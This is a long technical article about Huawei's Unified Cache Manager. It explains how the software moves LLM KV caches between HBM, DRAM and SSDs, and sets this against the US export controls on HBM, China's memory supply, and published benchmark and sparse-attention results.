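# Huawei's Unified Cache Manager and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory for Ascend chips

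## Why inference needs high-bandwidth memory and why Huawei is short of it

Unified Cache Manager (UCM) is software from the Chinese technology company Huawei for running large language models. Huawei announced it on 12 August 2025. It spreads the KV cache, a kind of working data, across high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits right beside the AI chip; DRAM, a server's ordinary main memory; and solid-state drives (SSDs), which use flash storage. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils UCM Algorithm to Cut HBM Reliance* (2025) and other press reports at the launch presented it as a way for China to depend less on HBM, which US export rules keep foreign makers from selling there. How far software can reduce that dependence depends on what a language model uses HBM for.

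### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, and it has two phases. The model processes the whole prompt at once in the prefill phase, then writes its answer one token at a time in the decode phase.

The two phases are connected by attention, the operation through which a model draws on earlier text. For every token, each layer of the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. To produce the next token, the model compares the newest query with the keys of all the tokens so far, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so inference software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them at each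 step. Prefill fills the cache, and each decode step reads it and adds an entry.

Its size follows from the shape of the model. Ganjihal (2026), in *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference*, gives a formula that comes to this for each token:

KV bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. In many models, a group of query heads shares one KV head, which makes the cache smaller. The head dimension is the length of each key or value.

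QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 64 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and each number takes 2 bytes at the usual precision. The keys and values for each token therefore take 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB. A prompt of 32,000 tokens, about the length of a short book, takes 8.4 GB.

Huawei calls its Ascend chips neural processing units (NPUs). *AMLA* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei engineers, describes the Ascend 910 as two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package, each with 64 GB of HBM, for a total of 128 GB. The weights of QwQ-32B, the roughly 32.5 billion numbers it learned in training, take up 65 GB. The remaining 63 GB has room for about seven of those 32,000-token requests, or somewhat fewer after accounting for the software's working memory. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, each cache takes 33.6 GB,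 so only one fits.

Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, note that the total cache grows in proportion to the number of simultaneous users, while the longest prompts that models accept have gone from tens of thousands of tokens to more than a million. Model designers have meanwhile reduced the cache each prompt needs. By Ganjihal's figures, a 4,000-token prompt takes 1.3 GB in Llama-3-70B, 0.27 GB in DeepSeek-V3 and 0.12 GB in the recent Qwen3.5-397B. QwQ-32B, the example above, takes a little over 1 GB, near the top of that range, so it makes remedies for large caches look more useful than they would be for models with smaller ones. Ganjihal argues that smaller caches still don't solve the problem, because total demand depends on the number of users times the length of their prompts, and both keep rising.

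### Capacity and bandwidth

HBM provides both capacity, the number of bytes that fit, and bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can read. The two phases of inference differ greatly in how much they depend on each, as a rough calculation for QwQ-32B shows.

In prefill, the chip can read the weights once for all 32,000 tokens. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, so the whole prompt needs about 2.1 quadrillion operations, not counting attention. Liao and colleagues report that their attention program runs at 614 trillion operations per second, which they put at 86.8% of the chip's maximum. That implies a maximum of about 707 trillion, so prefill takes at least three seconds. Reading 65 GB of weights at the chip's 3.2 TB/s takes only 0.02 seconds, so prefill is limited by arithmetic, and slower memory would hardly matter.

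In decode, by contrast, the chip has to read all the weights and the request's whole KV cache, 73.4 GB together, for each new token, and it does very little arithmetic with them. Reading that much at 3.2 TB/s takes 23 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most about 44 tokens per second however fast the processor is. If seven requests run together, they share one reading of the weights, but each still needs its own cache. The chip then reads 124 GB in 39 milliseconds and produces seven tokens, or about 180 per second in total. Memory capacity therefore affects speed too, because room for six more caches lets the same chip generate about four times as many tokens per second.

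Liao and colleagues measure the imbalance as arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte read. A common form of attention, with eight query heads to each KV head, performs 8 operations per byte in decode, while the Ascend 910 could perform about 220. DeepSeek's models instead use multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values into one shared vector and can reach an intensity of about 242. At that intensity, arithmetic speed rather than memory bandwidth limits the attention step, although the chip must still read the model's weights.

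DRAM and SSDs offer more capacity than HBM but far less bandwidth. The table below lists the ratings Ganjihal uses for a server with Nvidia's H100 chip, and the last column applies them to the 8.4 GB cache.

| Memory | Capacity | Delay before a read | Bandwidth | Time to read 8.4 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM on the chip package | 80 GB | about 100 ns | 3,350 GB/s | 2.5 ms |
| DRAM on an expansion link | 512 GB | 150 ns | 64 GB/s per module | 131 ms |
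| SSD | 2 TB or more | 13,000 ns | 7 GB/s | 1.2 s |

The DRAM row describes add-on memory connected over CXL, a new type of connection. Ordinary server DRAM is about as fast, based on Ganjihal's estimate of about 50 GB/s in practice over the standard PCIe link. Operators can also run several modules or drives in parallel. Faster memory costs more per gigabyte, so HBM is the most expensive, followed by DRAM and then flash. HBM costs more than ordinary DRAM because it is made of DRAM dies that manufacturers must also stack and wire to the processor through thousands of tiny connections.

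Fetching the cache from one SSD at every decode step would take more than a second per token, which is too slow to be useful. Fetching it once, before decode begins, takes 1.2 seconds, which is faster than the three or more seconds prefill would need to compute it again. Slower memory can therefore substitute for HBM's capacity when the data isn't needed at every step, but it can't substitute for HBM's bandwidth.

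### The US export rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security cut off the legal supply of HBM with its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, and exporters had to comply with the HBM controls from 31 December. (TrendForce, following Chinese press reports, gives 2 January 2025.) The agency justified the controls on the grounds that HBM provides the "memory capacity and bandwidth needed for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models".

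The rule covers HBM stacks that deliver more than 2 GB per second for each square millimetre, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). It also applies to stacks made outside the United States, because the US government claims authority over certain foreign goods whose makers rely on American technology, software or tools. Without that clause the rule would have done little, because South Korean companies dominate the HBM market. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026), citing Counterpoint Research, reports that SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, took 50% and 33% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and that the American company Micron took nearly all the rest.

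The export controls on HBM have a gap. When the memory is already attached to a processor, the restriction depends on the processor's performance, so a package with a weak processor can pass. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report by the news site The Information that traders use this route and remove the memory once it is in China. Nobody has published reliable figures for how much HBM reaches China this way.

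### What is left of the stockpile

Chinese firms bought heavily before the deadline. The research group Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of the stockpile in 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each, or about 166 million GB. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million GB of this, including memory lost in chips that failed in packaging. The remaining 45 million GB or so would equip 280,000 units of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025. Some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which by the same estimate saved enough stock for another 150,000 units. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out by the end of 2026.

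The smuggling estimate is the least certain. Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative. The 80% share is also an assumption. But even a stockpile 50% larger would only delay the shortage, because Huawei is raising its output from an estimated 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026.

Of those 1.5 million chips, 750,000 are a new model that probably carries no true HBM. Another 430,000 are 910Cs, whose memory comes from the old stock, and 80,000 more use smuggled HBM. The remaining 240,000, about one in six, use HBM from Chinese factories.

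### Chinese production

Nearly all of that Chinese HBM has to come from CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker. XMC, a much smaller firm, adds perhaps a tenth as much in Epoch AI's model. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 a month in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

Producing wafers does not guarantee usable memory, though. In August 2026 The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun to make small quantities of HBM3E, the type that most leading AI chips used in 2025. Popa relates that two months later, people close to the matter told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of the output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. CXMT expected limited production to begin within two months. In tests, its HBM3E performed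 more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. In late November, Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026) found that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet.

These reports make Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips look optimistic. Each chip would need four stacks, so Huawei would have needed almost a million working stacks in a year when the main supplier was still scrapping most of what it made. Older HBM3 from CXMT could account for part of the difference. Either way, Nvidia has far more HBM. Epoch AI estimates that it has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and that it will have 11 times as much in 2028.

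Prices also reflect the shortage. A Shenzhen broker quoted by Stan put the price of a unit of HBM3E in China at about $4,000 in late 2026, up from several hundred dollars a year before. *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Huawei raised the quoted price of its newest card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than RMB 250,000 (about $37,000). Four units of HBM3E at the broker's price would cost over 40% of that amount. Stan also reports that Huawei has asked some customers to supply their own memory for its next chip.

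### Huawei's own memory

In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei's Eric Xu (2025) announced two chips in September 2025 that have the same processor dies but different in-house memory, suited to different phases of inference. The Ascend 950PR, for prefill, uses a low-cost memory called HiBL 1.0. The Ascend 950DT, for decode and training, uses a fast memory called HiZQ 2.0. Xu's reasoning is that prefill depends mainly on arithmetic, while decode depends on memory bandwidth. He also said that with layered memory, prefill does not need a huge amount of memory on the chip itself.

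| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Mostly foreign HBM | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | In production from old stock |
| Ascend 950PR | HiBL 1.0 | 128 GB (112 GB on the first card) | 1.6 TB/s (1.4 TB/s) | In volume production since early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | HiZQ 2.0 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | First cluster running since mid-November |
| Ascend 960DT | Reportedly Samsung and SK Hynix HBM | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | Due in early 2027 |

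The 950PR has reached customers with less memory and bandwidth than Huawei promised. The first card to use it, the Atlas 350, has 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. Huawei calls the chip's memory, HiBL 1.0, a form of HBM. Epoch AI doubts this because the memory sits too far from the processor dies for HBM in what seems to be a photograph of the chip, and because the bandwidth is half that of the 910C. Its analysts think the memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones and laptops, which CXMT can make in large quantities.

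The 950DT arrived on schedule, at least in small numbers. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the start of the first cluster in mid-November. Downing points out that Huawei has not named the maker of its HBM, so the memory may be "in-house" more in design than in supply. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs of 2026 are a smaller 96 GB version, which has the same bandwidth and lets Huawei equip more chips with its scarce HBM stacks.

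The 960DT's capacity and bandwidth above come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), and the claim about Korean memory comes from Stan's account. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei will present a more ambitious design of its own at a conference in February 2027, a stack with twice as many data connections as today's HBM4. A design presented in a conference paper is still far from production, however.

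### DRAM and SSDs in 2026

Software that moves data out of HBM needs other memory to hold it, and DRAM is also scarce in 2026. Wang (2026), in *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, describes sharply higher profits and more pricing power for CXMT. According to Epoch AI, even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is cutting the memory on an upcoming flagship chip because of cost and supply.

The shortages of HBM and ordinary DRAM are connected because both start out on the same kind of wafer, so every wafer that CXMT turns into HBM is one fewer for server memory. Epoch AI estimates that HBM will use 9% of CXMT's DRAM wafers in 2026 and could use more than 30% by 2030. The 950PR's LPDDR probably comes from the same factories. A data centre that replaces HBM with ordinary DRAM gets more gigabytes from each wafer and avoids the difficult stacking, but in China it may well be waiting for memory from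 the same supplier.

Huawei's recent products extend further down the memory hierarchy, to flash. In September 2026 it introduced the OceanStor M900, a storage system for KV caches that holds up to 64 petabytes on SSDs. ServerNews' *До 64 Пбайт для KV-кеша* (2026) describes it as a response to the DRAM shortage that gives each NPU terabytes of space instead of gigabytes. Downing's *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI company MiniMax, a Huawei customer, also moves KV cache to SSDs when it runs its M4 model on the 950DT.

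Flash looks like the easiest of the three for a Chinese buyer to get, because the HBM controls don't apply to it and China has a large producer, YMTC. It may not be cheap, since Downing says YMTC is also having a record year, a sign of strong demand. Flash also wears out with rewriting, and a KV cache changes constantly. Huawei says the M900 can overwrite its drives completely 24 times a day, 16 times the usual rating, which would reduce what operators spend on replacing them.

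## How UCM stores and reuses the KV cache across three kinds of memory

UCM saves KV caches to DRAM and SSDs and fetches them back before decode begins, so the chip doesn't have to recompute them. Engineers call this prefix caching, because it works when a new prompt begins with text the model has already processed. This happens often, such as when a chatbot program resends the whole conversation with every new message, or when a law office asks fifty questions about the same contract.

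Huawei divides UCM into three components. The Connector plugs into the inference engine, the program that runs the model on the chips. This is usually the widely used open-source vLLM or its Ascend version, vLLM-Ascend. The Accelerator is a library of algorithms for managing the cache and for sparse attention, which uses only part of the earlier text. The Adapter reads and writes the cache on storage systems. According to vLLM's *UCM Store Deployment Guide*, UCM also runs on chips from Nvidia and two other Chinese makers, Moore Threads and MetaX.

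### One request, step by step

Take a prompt of 16,000 tokens. The engine cuts it into blocks of 128 tokens, the size that UCM's *PipelineStore* documentation recommends, which makes 125 blocks. It gives each block a hash, a short identifier computed from the block's own tokens and from the hash of the block before it. Two blocks therefore share a hash only if all the text up to that point is identical. The request then goes through four steps:

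1. The engine looks for the blocks in HBM, starting from the first.
2. UCM looks for the next ones in DRAM and on the SSDs, and stops at the first block it can't find.
3. UCM copies the blocks it found into HBM, and the chip computes the rest of the prompt.
4. UCM writes the newly computed blocks back to DRAM and storage for later requests.

The match has to be this strict because, from the second layer on, attention makes a token's key and value depend on all the tokens before it. The same paragraph therefore has a different KV cache after a different opening. If an application puts the current time at the top of every prompt, it gets no hits, even when the remaining 15,990 tokens never change.

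Step 3 matters most for the HBM shortage because the blocks return to HBM before the model starts generating its answer, so a running request uses as much HBM as it would without UCM. Prefix caching reduces the computation needed for prefill and keeps the caches of users who aren't currently waiting for an answer out of HBM.

### From the chip to the SSD

UCM's standard storage pipeline, "Cache|Posix", is named after its two parts. The Cache Store copies blocks between the chip and a buffer in the server's DRAM. The buffer is 256 GB by default, enough for about thirty QwQ-32B prompts of 32,000 tokens. The Posix Store copies blocks between that buffer and any storage the server can use as an ordinary file directory, such as a local SSD or shared network storage. By default, UCM never deletes anything from this last tier, so operators have to set a size limit themselves.

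UCM can load the cache while the chip computes. A model works through its layers in order, so it can start on the first layer as soon as that layer's keys and values arrive, while UCM fetches the next layer's. UCM's developers compared this layer-by-layer mode with loading whole blocks on four Ascend 910B4 chips. With 16 prompts of 32,000 tokens and 80% of the cache on SSD, the average time to first token (TTFT) was 15.6 seconds layer by layer and 18.7 seconds with whole blocks. With the entire cache on SSD, the difference was smaller, at 12.3 seconds layer by layer and 13.1 seconds with whole blocks, presumably because the chip had almost nothing left to compute during loading.

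Unlike a cache inside one server, shared storage keeps blocks through a restart and lets any server use what another has computed. It also gives operators a simple way to run prefill and decode on separate machines, the arrangement Huawei intends for its 950PR and 950DT chips. The prefill machine writes the finished cache to the shared directory, and the decode machine reads it like an ordinary cache hit. This requires a round trip through storage, so vLLM's guide also describes a faster route, in which a program called Mooncake sends the cache directly from one machine to the other and UCM handles only prefix caching on the prefill side.

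### The benchmarks on Nvidia chips

The benchmarks in UCM's guide to the standard pipeline used Nvidia H100 chips, not Ascend chips. The developers ran QwQ-32B on four H100s and a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 on eight. They switched off the cache in HBM, put 80% of each prompt's cache on SSD, and compared the time to first token with that of plain vLLM, which recomputed the whole prompt.

| Model | Prompt length | Requests at once | TTFT, recomputed | TTFT, 80% from SSD | Reduction |
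|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 4,000 | 1 | 223 ms | 157 ms | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 32,000 | 1 | 1,512 ms | 635 ms | 58% |
| QwQ-32B | 32,000 | 16 | 11,892 ms | 4,790 ms | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32,000 | 1 | 3,087 ms | 1,073 ms | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16,000 | 16 | 11,752 ms | 4,000 ms | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32,000 | 16 | 38,644 ms | 19,910 ms | 48% |

The comparison favors UCM because the test disabled plain vLLM's ability to reuse prefixes that are still in HBM. The storage was also fast. In the single 32,000-token request, UCM had to load 6.7 GB for QwQ-32B in less than 635 milliseconds, which requires more than 10 GB/s, while one SSD of the kind in the earlier table reads 7 GB/s.

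DeepSeek-R1's gain unexpectedly falls in the last row, where the load is heaviest, possibly because the chips run out of HBM. Sixteen caches of 32,000 tokens take up about 36 GB, and vLLM normally keeps a full copy of DeepSeek's cache on each chip when it splits the model this way. The compressed weights take up roughly another 44 GB per chip, which would fill an H100's 80 GB and leave no working space. Some requests would then have to wait for others to finish, however quickly the SSDs could deliver their caches.

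The documentation also has an example in which storage holds the entire prompt. The test sends twelve 16,000-token prompts to the smaller model Qwen2.5-14B at once, then sends the same twelve again. The average TTFT fell 81%, from 15,002 to 2,874 milliseconds. Even with every block a hit, that is less than the 90% Huawei claimed at launch, as reported by TrendForce. The second run probably didn't use the SSD either, because the twelve caches take about 38 GB, which fits easily in the DRAM buffer, and the instructions don't include a restart to empty it.

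### When loading beats recomputing

Whether storage is fast enough depends on how long the chip would need to compute the same tokens. In the QwQ-32B test, recomputing 32,000 tokens took 1,512 milliseconds, or 47.3 microseconds per token. The KV cache for each token is 256 KiB, so the break-even point is

262,144 bytes ÷ 47.3 microseconds ≈ 5.5 GB/s

UCM gets a request its first token sooner only if it can load the cache faster than that rate. Otherwise, the chip may as well recompute it. The figure applies to one request on an otherwise idle server. Sixteen simultaneous requests share both the processors and the storage, so the storage needs to deliver about 5.5 GB/s to the server in total, not to each request.

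A slower chip lowers the threshold because it takes longer to recompute each token. A model with a compact cache lowers it too, because there is less to load.

| Model and hardware | Recomputation per token | KV cache per token | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B on four H100s | 47 µs | 262 KB | 5.5 GB/s |
| QwQ-32B on one Ascend 910, at full arithmetic speed | 92 µs | 262 KB | 2.8 GB/s |
| DeepSeek-R1 on eight H100s | 96 µs | 70 KB | 0.7 GB/s |

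The Ascend row uses the arithmetic limit from the previous section. Real programs run below that limit, so the true threshold is even lower. Prefix caching therefore helps Huawei's customers more than Nvidia's, given the same drives. The DeepSeek row shows that this kind of software is still useful for models with compact caches. Compact caches reduce the need for HBM, but they also make fetching a stored cache much faster than recomputing it.

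Longer prompts also favor loading the cache over recomputing it. NVIDIA, which sells a storage tier for KV caches, notes that the cache grows in proportion to the prompt, while the work of recomputing it grows much faster. An operator may benefit from loading even below the threshold, because the chip can serve other requests while one request's cache loads.

### Results on Ascend

The largest published test on Huawei's chips is in vLLM's guide. It used eight servers with 64 Ascend 910B3 chips in all, half for prefill and half for decode, connected to Huawei's OceanStor A800 storage. The model was GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai. To fill the cache, the testers first sent the opening 80% of each of 128 prompts. They then sent all 128 full prompts at once.

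| Prompt length | TTFT, recomputed | TTFT, cache in HBM | TTFT, UCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 140.7 s | 108.9 s | 51.9 s |
| 64,000 | 181.9 s | 144.4 s | 69.7 s |
| 128,000 | 268.0 s | 267.7 s | 105.1 s |

These waits are long because 128 requests were queuing for the same 32 prefill chips. Unlike the H100 test, this one compares UCM with an HBM cache, and UCM's TTFT was less than half as long at every length. UCM was faster even though SSDs are slower than HBM, because the prefill chips worked as four separate groups, each with its own cache, and a request often landed in a group that hadn't cached its text. With shared storage, every group can load every block. A scheduler that sends each request to the right group would have narrowed the gap, but this test didn't include one. The guide lists not needing such a scheduler among UCM's advantages. Its start-up commands limit prompts to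 17,000 tokens, so they can't be the exact settings behind these figures.

UCM shortened the wait for the first token but did not speed up the tokens after it, which took 64 to 66 milliseconds each in all nine runs, with or without UCM. This is what one would expect if decode still reads everything from HBM.

A storage researcher makes the same point in Leiphone's *华为已为KV Cache单独做存储，专用SSD规格却还没定下来*, a Chinese report from October 2026 that gives its interviewees pseudonyms. The researcher says the aim of moving KV caches to external storage is to buy less DRAM and more SSD, and that it does much less to relieve HBM. Before such systems, operators who wanted to keep old caches put them in DRAM, so the SSDs replace DRAM. A manager at a storage company told Leiphone that it may take five or even ten terabytes of SSD to replace one terabyte of DRAM, although DRAM costs tens of times as much per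 terabyte.

### Compression, and cases where caching fails

The 910B4 test mentioned above measured a compression module that halves the cache before it goes to SSD. UCM's compression guide gives results for Qwen2.5-14B with the DRAM cache switched off. With 16 prompts of 32,000 tokens, all on SSD, compression cut the TTFT from 12.3 to 7.5 seconds in the layer-by-layer mode. With a single prompt of 8,000 tokens and half of it on SSD, compression slowed the test by 9%, because the server's processor spent more time unpacking the data than the smaller files saved. The guide calls the method lossless, but no lossless method can halve every possible input, and the guide has no accuracy test to show what happens to data that won't shrink that far.

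The same test shows that loading the KV cache from SSD can take longer than recomputing it. The test had no run without a cache, but it did compare partial and full caches. Without compression, the TTFT for 16 prompts of 8,000 tokens was 2.6 seconds when 80% of the cache was on SSD and 4.2 seconds when all of it was, so loading the last fifth took longer than computing it. At 32,000 tokens, the full cache was faster, at 12.3 seconds compared with 15.6, because recomputing long prompts takes more computation.

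Short prompts gain little, as the 4,000-token row for QwQ-32B shows, and UCM has a setting to ignore prompts below a chosen length. Prompts that rarely repeat are a worse problem, because UCM wears out the SSD's flash by writing caches that it never reads again.

How often text repeats depends on the application. *AI Coding，正在把存储推向前台* (2026), a DoNews column, puts the repeated share at more than 95% in each round of a coding task and describes tasks at a bank that take over 200 rounds. The column reads like promotion for storage vendors, but the share is plausible for an agent that resends its whole history at every step. At such high hit rates, small gains matter because going from 90% to 95% halves the tokens left to compute. However, Leiphone's researcher warns that the last few percentage points can take a lot of extra storage.

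UCM has a "lite" mode that records how many blocks would have been hits, without storing or loading any of them. The documentation suggests running it before deciding whether to adopt UCM.

### The storage Huawei sells for it

UCM is free software, and Huawei earns money from the hardware used with it. Its *AI Inference Acceleration Solution* packages UCM with the OceanStor A series of storage systems. The A800, used in the 64-chip test, is network storage that can grow to clusters of more than an exabyte (a million terabytes), according to Computer Weekly's *Huawei launches exabyte-scale OceanStor A800 at AI workloads*. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* gives the bandwidth of the smaller A600 as 160 GB/s, which would be enough to keep about 29 four-chip H100 servers at the QwQ-32B break-even point. StorageNewsletter (2026) reported in May that Huawei was replacing the A600 with the A800.

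The M900, Huawei's flash system of September 2026, goes further by bypassing the server's processor. According to Huawei's release, translated in China Money Network's *Huawei Launches OceanStor M900 AI Memory Storage to Accelerate AI Inference* (2026), NPUs read the SSDs directly over UnifiedBus, the network that also connects the chips of a large Ascend cluster. Huawei puts the access delay at 60 microseconds, down from milliseconds, and the total bandwidth of a 64-petabyte cluster at 40 TB/s. It also claims that the M900 doubles throughput and halves TTFT in AI programming, but it has published no test design for those two figures.

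The shorter delay matters most for layer-by-layer loading, which breaks the cache into small pieces. One layer of one QwQ-32B block is 512 KiB, and an SSD reads that in about 75 microseconds. If each read starts with a millisecond delay, the drive is idle most of the time unless many reads run in parallel.

An M900 cluster's 40 TB/s could not replace much HBM, since ten Ascend 950DT chips together have that much HBM bandwidth. If the cluster served 8,192 NPUs, the number Huawei plans for a single supernode (a group of closely linked chips), each would get about 7.8 TB of space and 4.9 GB/s. That is fast enough to load a long prompt in a couple of seconds, but roughly 800 times too slow for decode on a 950DT. LeMagIT's *Stockage : Huawei propose disponibilité et fonctions inédites pour l’IA* (2026) reported that Huawei began selling both the A800 and M900 configurations in Europe in late November.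 For now, Leiphone's researcher expects most operators to fill the DRAM and SSDs they already have before they buy a separate system.

### Mooncake, LMCache and CloudMatrix384

Several systems did much of this before UCM. Mooncake, which Moonshot AI (the Chinese company behind the Kimi chatbot) and researchers at Tsinghua University described in 2024, combines the DRAM and SSDs of many servers into one pool for KV caches. LMCache, which researchers at the University of Chicago started, also dates from 2024. Like UCM, it plugs into vLLM and moves caches to DRAM, local disks or remote storage. Two months before UCM's launch, Zuo and colleagues' paper on CloudMatrix384, Huawei's cluster of 384 Ascend chips, described a shared pool of server DRAM that every NPU can reach over the cluster's fast network.

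The main difference between a DRAM pool and UCM is where they keep the shared copy. A DRAM pool returns data faster, but its capacity is limited by the servers' memory, and it loses its contents when they fail. UCM keeps the lasting copy on central storage and uses DRAM as a buffer in front of it. Operators can also combine the two. UCM's *Mooncake Store* documentation recommends Mooncake as the DRAM tier with SSDs behind it, and reports that Mooncake cut GLM-4.7's time to first token (TTFT) from 16.7 to 4.4 seconds for prompts of 32,000 tokens with a 90% hit rate. With a 50% hit rate, the TTFT was 11.5 seconds.

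Huawei calls its memory service, which extends the chips' own memory with DRAM, an "industry first" in a release carried by AAP's *Huawei Cloud*. According to Fierce Network's *Huawei launches full-stack data infrastructure solution of AI data centers*, the company also calls its Context Memory Storage the first to support different makers' chips. Mooncake and LMCache already stored, found and reloaded caches across several kinds of memory, so a claim that UCM was the first complete solution would be hard to defend. UCM now includes Mooncake as well as CacheBlend, a method from the group behind LMCache. Huawei could better defend the narrower claim that it combined prefix caching, sparse attention, support for Ascend chips and its own storage systems in one package.

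## How UCM keeps only part of the KV cache in HBM while the model writes

Even with prefix caching, the 8.4 GB cache of a 32,000-token prompt in QwQ-32B has to stay in HBM until the model finishes its answer. At each decode step, the Ascend 910 reads the cache from HBM in about 2.6 milliseconds, while reading it from a single SSD would take 1.2 seconds. Software can instead keep most of the cache outside HBM during decode by loading only a small selection of it.

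Part of the cache can be enough because, at any one step, a few earlier tokens usually get most of the attention weight and the rest hardly affect the result. Sparse attention computes over only those few, but they are hard to find because they change as the answer goes on. *HATA* (Gong, Yi et al., 2025), a paper written partly at Huawei, points out that an exact search has to read every key, and the keys make up half of the cache. Practical methods therefore use something much smaller than the keys to guess which ones will score highest.

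### Loading blocks while the chip computes

UCM's *Sparse Attention* documentation describes a common procedure for its methods:

1. During prefill, the chip computes the full cache as usual, and UCM copies it to storage.
2. During decode, UCM scores the stored blocks against the current query, using a short summary of each block.
3. UCM loads the best blocks into HBM, where they replace blocks that have become less relevant.
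4. UCM also writes newly generated blocks to storage, so that later searches can find them.

The scheduler reserves HBM only for the selected blocks. ESA, a simple method that UCM's developers wrote as an example for others, needs 20% to 30% of the usual space.

ESA also overlaps loading with computation. With the settings in UCM's *ESA* documentation, it works in periods of ten tokens. It starts a search in the second step of a period, then collects the result and begins loading in the last step. The model keeps using the old blocks until the next period starts, then switches to the new ones. The chip doesn't have to wait if the blocks arrive in time, but each selection is between 9 and 18 tokens old when the model uses it. If the answer suddenly turns to another part of the prompt, the right blocks arrive late. ESA always keeps the first block and the two most recent ones, whatever their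 scores.

### KVstar

KVstar was UCM's most direct attempt to save HBM capacity. According to UCM's *KVstar* documentation, it moves the entire cache to storage but keeps a copy of about 25% of it in HBM, and updates that copy every eight generation steps. The server's CPU searches the cache for the entries to keep in HBM. To search fast enough, it compares only a quarter of each key's dimensions and treats tokens in pairs.

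KVstar scores each of these pairs and counts the scores as votes for the blocks that contain them. It combines votes from several recent queries, because with a single query it might fetch a block only to discard it at the next search.

The possible gain is large. The table applies the 25% share to QwQ-32B on the dual-die Ascend 910, with 32,000-token prompts. Its figures don't account for working memory and assume that loading never delays the chip.

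| | Whole cache in HBM | 25% in HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Cache in HBM per request | 8.4 GB | 2.1 GB |
| Requests that fit | 7 | 30 |
| Time to read the weights, per step | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Time to read the caches, per step | 18 ms | 20 ms |
| Total tokens per second | 180 | 750 |

KVstar's weak point is loading cache into HBM. The thirty requests have 63 GB of selected cache in total, and the eight steps between selections take 320 milliseconds. Replacing all of the cache in that time would require almost 200 GB/s, about four times what a standard PCIe link carries in practice. The chip can reach the speed in the table only if at least three-quarters of the blocks stay the same from one selection to the next and KVstar doesn't reload them. The documentation listed this feature, called incremental transfer, as "coming soon". It said the same of the speed results, so the fourfold gain is an upper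 limit that Huawei never showed KVstar reaching.

The developers measured KVstar's accuracy with the model Qwen2.5-14B on DuReader, a set of Chinese questions about several documents. The F1 score measures how closely an answer's words match those of a reference answer, on a scale up to 100. With KVstar, it fell from 32.20 to 29.93 on Nvidia's H20 chip, a loss of 7%, and from 32.46 to 31.08 on an Ascend 910B, a loss of 4%. One dataset is too little to tell whether the difference between the chips is meaningful. ESA scored 28.73 on DuReader with the same model but kept only 20% of the blocks, so KVstar's extra memory may explain part of its lead.

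### GSA, from block averages to hash codes

The first version of GSA (Geometric Sparse Attention), UCM's other main method, summarized each block by the average of its keys. The chip sent its queries to the server's processor, which picked the blocks whose averages best matched the queries. UCM's *GSA* documentation for that version gives results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on two H20 chips, with prompts of more than 4,000 tokens and 30% of the cache selected.

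| Dataset | Task | Full attention | GSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | Questions about one text | 23.01 | 22.42 |
| MultiFieldQA (Chinese) | Questions about one text | 54.97 | 52.95 |
| HotpotQA | Questions across several texts | 39.80 | 36.99 |
| DuReader (Chinese) | Questions across several texts | 24.86 | 24.32 |
| GovReport | Summaries | 24.45 | 23.28 |
| VCSUM (Chinese) | Summaries | 15.13 | 14.40 |
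| Average | | 30.37 | 29.06 |

The average loss is 4%. HotpotQA loses the most, 7%, probably because its questions need facts from more than one passage, and missing one fact can make the answer wrong.

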